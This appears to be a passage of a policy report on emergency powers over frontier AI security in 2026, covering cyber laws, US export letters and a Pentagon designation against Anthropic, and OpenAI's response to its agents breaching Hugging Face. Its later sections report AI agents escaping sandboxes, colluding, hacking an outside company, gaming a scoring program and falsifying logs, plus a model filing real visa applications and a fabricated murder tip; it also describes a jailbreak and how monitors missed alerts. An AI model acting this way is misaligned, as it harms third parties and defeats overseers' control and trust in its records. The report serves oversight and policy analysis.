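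No action direction or intervention has become public. In November 2023, hackers broke into DP World, which handles about 40% of Australia's container trade. The company disconnected its ports from the internet and reopened them within days. As far as is publicly known, it worked with the government voluntarily. The powers may have encouraged companies to cooperate, but a good record of cooperation doesn't establish this, since companies might have cooperated anyway.

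The Act does not list AI developers either. A developer could fall under data storage or processing if its systems mainly served governments or other critical infrastructure, but the Act covers only assets in Australia. The Australian government could not use these powers to protect model weights kept in American data centres.

### Damage by government technicians

Microsoft and other technology companies opposed the intervention power when Parliament was considering it. They argued that outsiders who did not know a company's network could make an incident worse. An engineer who isolates the wrong server, for instance, may cut off a service customers depend on or destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. The Act also protects the technicians from liability if they act within their powers, so a company might have to pay for their mistakes.

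The government replied that interventions were a last resort, and the Act reflects this. The minister must normally consult the company before ordering an action or an intervention, unless the delay would make the response less effective. The technical feasibility test should also rule out some reckless plans, but only if officials understand the system well enough to judge what is feasible.

In 2021, Rachel Noble, then head of the Signals Directorate, gave the best evidence for compulsory powers when she told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that had been slow to cooperate after an attack. Her agency had waited five days for basic information about the network, and two weeks after the attack it could still offer only general advice. Attackers hit the company again three months later. The example supports the power to demand information more than the power to intervene,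 because the agency's main difficulty was not knowing enough about the network.

The objection would be stronger for a frontier AI developer, whose training systems may contain thousands of specialised chips running software that few outsiders have seen. Visiting technicians might also need access to the model weights, which would make the weights easier to steal. The technicians could more safely help to disconnect a system, or watch the company's engineers do it.

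The British bill does not let government technicians take over a company's response, but a direction can still contain a bad instruction. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 48* (2026), an MP asked what would happen if a company replied that the measure would not work. Narayan expected the two sides to discuss it first. If they still disagreed, the government could penalize the company for refusing. A direction could also require the company to appoint an outside security expert, who might spot a mistake before it caused damage.

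### Secret directions and Parliament

Under the British bill, ministers must lay each direction before Parliament unless doing so would harm national security or unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on the bill, pointed out that MPs might never learn that a secret direction existed. He suggested reporting such directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material.

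Narayan said yes when asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions. His letter of 19 February 2026 was more cautious. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), he wrote that ministers "could" let people read directions in private rooms or brief individual opposition spokespeople. Spencer objected that this fell short of the earlier assurance.

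Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 also let ministers give directions to telecoms companies without telling Parliament if disclosure would harm national security. For more than a decade, governments used this power to collect records of people's communications in bulk, which they admitted only in November 2015. In 2016, the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence services ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy before that admission. Parliament has since replaced the power.

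Australia has firmer safeguards than Britain. After officials use the emergency powers, the Home Affairs department must report to the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security, and an independent inspector-general oversees the Signals Directorate. Companies have fewer ways to challenge these decisions, because the Australian Parliament excluded the decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, though the constitution still lets courts stop unlawful acts. A British minister could adopt the reporting duty without revealing anything to attackers, since Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already handles such secrets.

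## Export-control letters and procurement powers used on AI companies

The United States has no general law like those in Britain and Australia that let a minister order a private company to secure its computers. Instead, it has applied older powers over exports, defence production and government purchasing to companies that make AI models or the chips they run on. The fastest is a letter from the Commerce Department that can restrict one company's exports as soon as it arrives. In June 2026 such a letter led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer within hours. None of these powers clearly lets the government tell a developer how to protect its model weights inside the United States.

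### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian products need an export licence, normally by adding them to a published list. Its regulations also require a licence for other products if the exporter knows, or "is informed" by BIS, that they might reach certain military or intelligence users. BIS can notify a single company through an "is informed" letter, and the licence requirement then applies at once. BIS does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone first.

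The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS does not have to prove good cause for skipping public comment. A company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company that deliberately ignores the letter risks a fine of up to $1 million, and the people responsible risk up to 20 years in prison.

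The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). TSA's directives, by contrast, lapse after 90 days unless a board from several departments ratifies them.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received one of these letters on 26 August 2022. From that day it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The company told investors that about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. Within a week the government let it continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100. The letter served as an interim measure for six weeks, until 7 October, when BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that also bound Nvidia's competitors.

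A second letter, on 9 April 2025, covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the existing rules. Five days later the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion. An authority can issue such a letter in a day, but the company may have spent years and billions of dollars relying on the earlier rules.

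### Model weights as exports

BIS could use a letter to require a licence before a developer stores model weights in a foreign data centre or sends them to a partner abroad. The letter could also cover foreign employees in the United States, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). BIS could then attach conditions to the licence, such as encrypting the weights or limiting who can copy them.

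However, this power depends on an export, so BIS could not use it to make a developer patch its servers in Texas, vet its American employees or cap the data leaving a domestic training cluster. Even where it applies, it may do harm. The law professor Rozenshtein warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

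BIS has issued only one general rule controlling model weights. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

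It also tied chip exports to security. Companies that wanted to install large numbers of advanced chips in most other countries could apply for an approved status, which required them to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. This is probably the most effective way to improve data-centre security through export law, because operators need the chips and BIS can withdraw the status. But it mainly protects sites abroad, and approving operators takes too long for an emergency.

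On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials argued that it would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rescinded rule contained the list category that would have covered model weights. When the government wanted to restrict a model thirteen months later, it had no published control to apply and sent a letter instead.

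### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world.

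The requirement applied "until further notice" and came with a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He gave no technical details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards through prompting, and used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities.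 In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, claimed that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It had tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same exploit code.

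More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions on Fable. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension took very little away from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government did not publish any of its own. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

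Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who for two weeks had needed a licence to work on the model.

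Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

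The government therefore obtained a new safeguard within weeks, even though it had no clear power to order one. But everyone, including cyber defenders, lost access to both models, and the new safeguard did not protect the weights from theft. An order to block the reported technique within a few days would have been much less disruptive, though a developer would need enough time to build and test the fix.

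### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although users only send prompts and receive answers over the internet and never receive the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

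The government might answer that competitors with access to a model can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review considers the argument weak because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

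Rozenshtein sees a better argument for controlling particular answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the June letter restricted all foreign use of the models, not just dangerous answers. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest.

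The letter's scope was also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Lutnick also relied on a clause in the 2018 Act about interim controls on emerging technologies. According to Mondaq, nobody had used these grounds before to impose such a broad requirement.

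Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in a Washington court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on them. A restriction can therefore cause most of its harm before a judge considers whether it is lawful.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to secure supplies for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act in an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations. The companies had to describe their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their model weights from theft.

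The Commerce Department began demanding the information within about three months. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department did not finalize the rule.

Critics argued that the Act was meant for defence supplies, not for supervising private AI research. No court decided the question. Even on the government's reading, the information clause only allowed officials to ask questions. If a developer had reported that hundreds of employees could copy its weights, officials could not have used the clause to make it reduce the number. Refusing to answer carried a penalty of at most a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine was small for a large company, although the risk of prison might have worried its executives.

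Other parts of the Act let the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. This power could help a developer get scarce security equipment quickly, but it is a poor basis for telling the developer how to run its network. The reports could still have given officials a list of frontier developers and their existing protections before an emergency.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

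The government can also refuse to buy from a company and stop its contractors from using the company's products. In February 2026, the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 pm on a Friday to agree, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). After Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced on social media that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

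The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers defence purchases, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and applies to agencies across the government. Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it did not receive the formal § 4713 determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. In August she ruled that it was illegal, baseless and retaliatory, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

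On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict (MeriTalk). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa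 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged this ruling as well by mid-November. Unless Anthropic wins, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

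A designation doesn't require a developer to secure anything. The government could threaten a designation to get better security, but the threat would put little pressure on a company with few government customers, and carrying it out would leave the weights as exposed as before. The September ruling might also discourage some emergency safeguards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court treated Anthropic's ability to send software updates as part of the risk, but a developer may need to send one to block a newly discovered attack. An update that also stopped the model from doing a task the military wanted could satisfy the Commerce Department and still worry the Pentagon.

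### Discretion and disfavoured companies

By June 2026 Anthropic was in court against the administration that sent it the export letter, so critics feared that officials were using security powers to punish a company they disliked. CEPA, a foreign policy research group, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable before its release, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

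Some evidence weighs against reading the letter as retaliation. The complaint reportedly came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and so had reason to want it to succeed. The government also lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be surprising if it had mainly wanted to damage the company. Without the government's technical assessment, outsiders cannot tell how much politics influenced the letter. The case for retaliation is much stronger for the first Pentagon designation, because a judge examined the evidence and found that it was retaliatory.

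Officials can also use their discretion over licences for aims that have little to do with security. In August 2025, after officials had indicated that they would grant licences for H20 sales in China, Trump said that Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The payment would not reduce any security risk that the chips posed.

Several proposals would limit this discretion. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that the tester found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. An independent test might take too long in an emergency, but the government could restrict a model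 for a few days and let the restriction lapse unless the tester confirmed the danger.

A tester would also need a standard for deciding which jailbreaks justify an order. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have a commercial interest in where the threshold lies, so a regulator should set it.

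Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, wanted transparent rules that apply equally to every company instead of private letters. BIS could come close to this with an existing tool, category 0Y521, which is a temporary part of the control list. Mondaq suggests that BIS could describe the dangerous capabilities in technical terms and add them to this category. All developers would then know what required a licence, and BIS could still act without public comment. But this would not solve the dispute over remote access, or let BIS order security measures inside the United States. Congress would have to pass a law for that.

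Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The president's June executive order had created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and Kessler warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for developers that did not take part. The threat may persuade companies to join, but they still do not know which findings would lead to another letter.

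## The Hugging Face breach and the restrictions OpenAI set itself

In July 2026 OpenAI, the frontier developer that makes ChatGPT, learned that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August it found that Astra, a model still in development, might be even better at hacking. OpenAI imposed interim security requirements that restricted its own work within about a day of each discovery. No authority had ordered it to do so, and it decided for itself when the work could start again.

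### The attack and the missed warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Many agents given these unsolved tasks looked for a way to cheat.

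Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into Hugging Face's servers by using login details that other people had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They took more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

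OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package service, so they rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

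### Containment in July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. It told Hugging Face immediately and the public a day later.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model it had never intended to release. It also moved the model's weights into restricted storage and began to re-encrypt them.

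One of these measures was incomplete. By 23 July staff had reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models, but six days later OpenAI found and stopped another version. A regulator that accepted the first report without checking would have wrongly believed for almost a week that the shutdown was complete. CISA had run into the same problem when agencies reported that they had patched Cisco devices that were still vulnerable.

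### The restrictions on Astra

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

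OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

OpenAI acted when the Critical rating was only a possibility, and did not confirm it until 1 September. It only had to convince its own managers, whereas a government agency would have needed evidence that could survive a court challenge. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra's release. The White House did not demand incident reports from developers until October.

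Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but another model from the same family regained control of OpenAI's package service on 19 July, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed two more restrictions, both on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The pause had apparently ended before OpenAI announced it, so outsiders could not have checked it while it lasted.

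| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 20 July | Still disabled in late August |
| Training and use of the research model mainly responsible | By 25 July | Still locked away in late August |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the July breach | After two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | Case by case |
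| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | September | 1 October |

### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time, and gave priority to safety research when moving work into the new environments. It set three main security conditions:

- Code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox.
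- A single break-in must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- Automated monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the July attack, uses tools.

The monitors page staff if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily by comparing the time of each alert with the time the run stopped.

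OpenAI set a vaguer condition for its largest run. Smaller runs had to provide more evidence that the model was aligned with its developers' intentions. Neither the August announcement nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) specifies what evidence would be sufficient. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August after putting its new requirements in place, but did not say who had confirmed that they were met.

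The likely reviewers were both inside the organisation. OpenAI's incident report mentions its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff who advise the company's leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is more independent than the staff group. A nuclear plant, by contrast, needed written permission from a federal official to relax the 2002 security order.

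OpenAI estimated that one of the restrictions, monitoring, added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the investigation's computing cost at $4 million to $15 million.

### The September breach

Less than a month after the restart, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the internet. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

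The new sandbox rules had failed, but the monitoring worked much better than in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence than this replay, because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it built the monitors. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June staff let the test continue.

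The second pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models under tighter rules. In August it still let some research workloads fetch live web pages with approval, but it now trains frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new environment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI also reviewed its agents' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

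### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own records and found the three incidents it reported on 30 July. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Reuters, and briefly paused its internal ones.

Before outside testing resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, tests must run without internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and make sure the task can be solved. Testers must state in each prompt what is off limits, and a monitor must end any run in which the model violates those limits. An inspector could check most of these conditions more easily than OpenAI's requirement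 for better evidence of alignment.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. During that freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and readmitted each one only after fixing it. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

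In mid-August, before Anthropic described these pauses publicly, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies. Anthropic had just published a risk report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. That conclusion is compatible with pausing particular environments, but it left Anthropic to judge its own compliance. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what happened in its incidents.

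### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. They published their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), on 26 August. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

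The investigation was originally planned for two days. The first set of records contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated from it that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

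METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal solutions, but METR and Redwood concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had got them. If so, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

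The investigation was weaker as an audit of OpenAI's security, because the agreed questions concerned only the agents. They did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the investigators looked only at events from 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not assess OpenAI's decisions to let testing continue in June or to restart it on 7 July.

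The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the model mainly responsible. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the log showed a different command from the one they had run. The cases found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered other records. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained control of the system that stored them.

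The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but doubted they would have caught it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators stated that no undisclosed redaction was important to their conclusions. They also admitted considering, while drafting, whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board,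 the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The reader suggested that the law should require such access after serious incidents if companies refused it.

METR and Redwood later examined OpenAI's defences as well. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, they reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This examination is closer to the audit an interim requirement needs, because it tested the safeguards instead of reconstructing an earlier failure.

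### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks that is already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

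The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed guidelines. Under these, developers should penalise cheating during training, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitor models live with a system that can pause a run automatically. They should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would have removed one of METR's main doubts about its evidence. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by employees or customers.

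By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the board committee's oversight. A regulator could make that review compulsory and ask to see the safety case, much as the NRC approved each plant's security plan. It would also need staff who could judge whether the safety case was sound, and the right to have them test the sandbox.

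## The White House demand for incident reports, October 2026

On 9 October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". Until then OpenAI, Anthropic and others had mostly decided for themselves when to disclose what their agents had done. The task force cited no law that required companies to report, and named no penalty for those that didn't. Within five weeks the government had published voluntary guidance on incidents, and the task force was recommending protection from liability to encourage reports.

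### The June order and the September accord

The administration's existing policy was voluntary. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells the director of the NSA to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

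Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from sending Anthropic its export letter ten days later. The order does not mention incident reports, and a president cannot impose a duty on private companies by executive order without some basis in a statute or the Constitution.

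Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it creates lasting institutions. Those institutions had little to do with incidents. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the testing framework drawn up under the order had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, although the Hugging Face attack had been such an incident. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and the few companies that had seen it were largely relying on their memory of it.

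On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on their responsibilities. It endorses independent auditors, precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and action on unintended model behaviour. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

Trump created the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Defense Department technology chief Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

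### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Four days later, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

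In a separate test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it, but a spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The company thought the model was producing example content and did not mean to mislead anyone.

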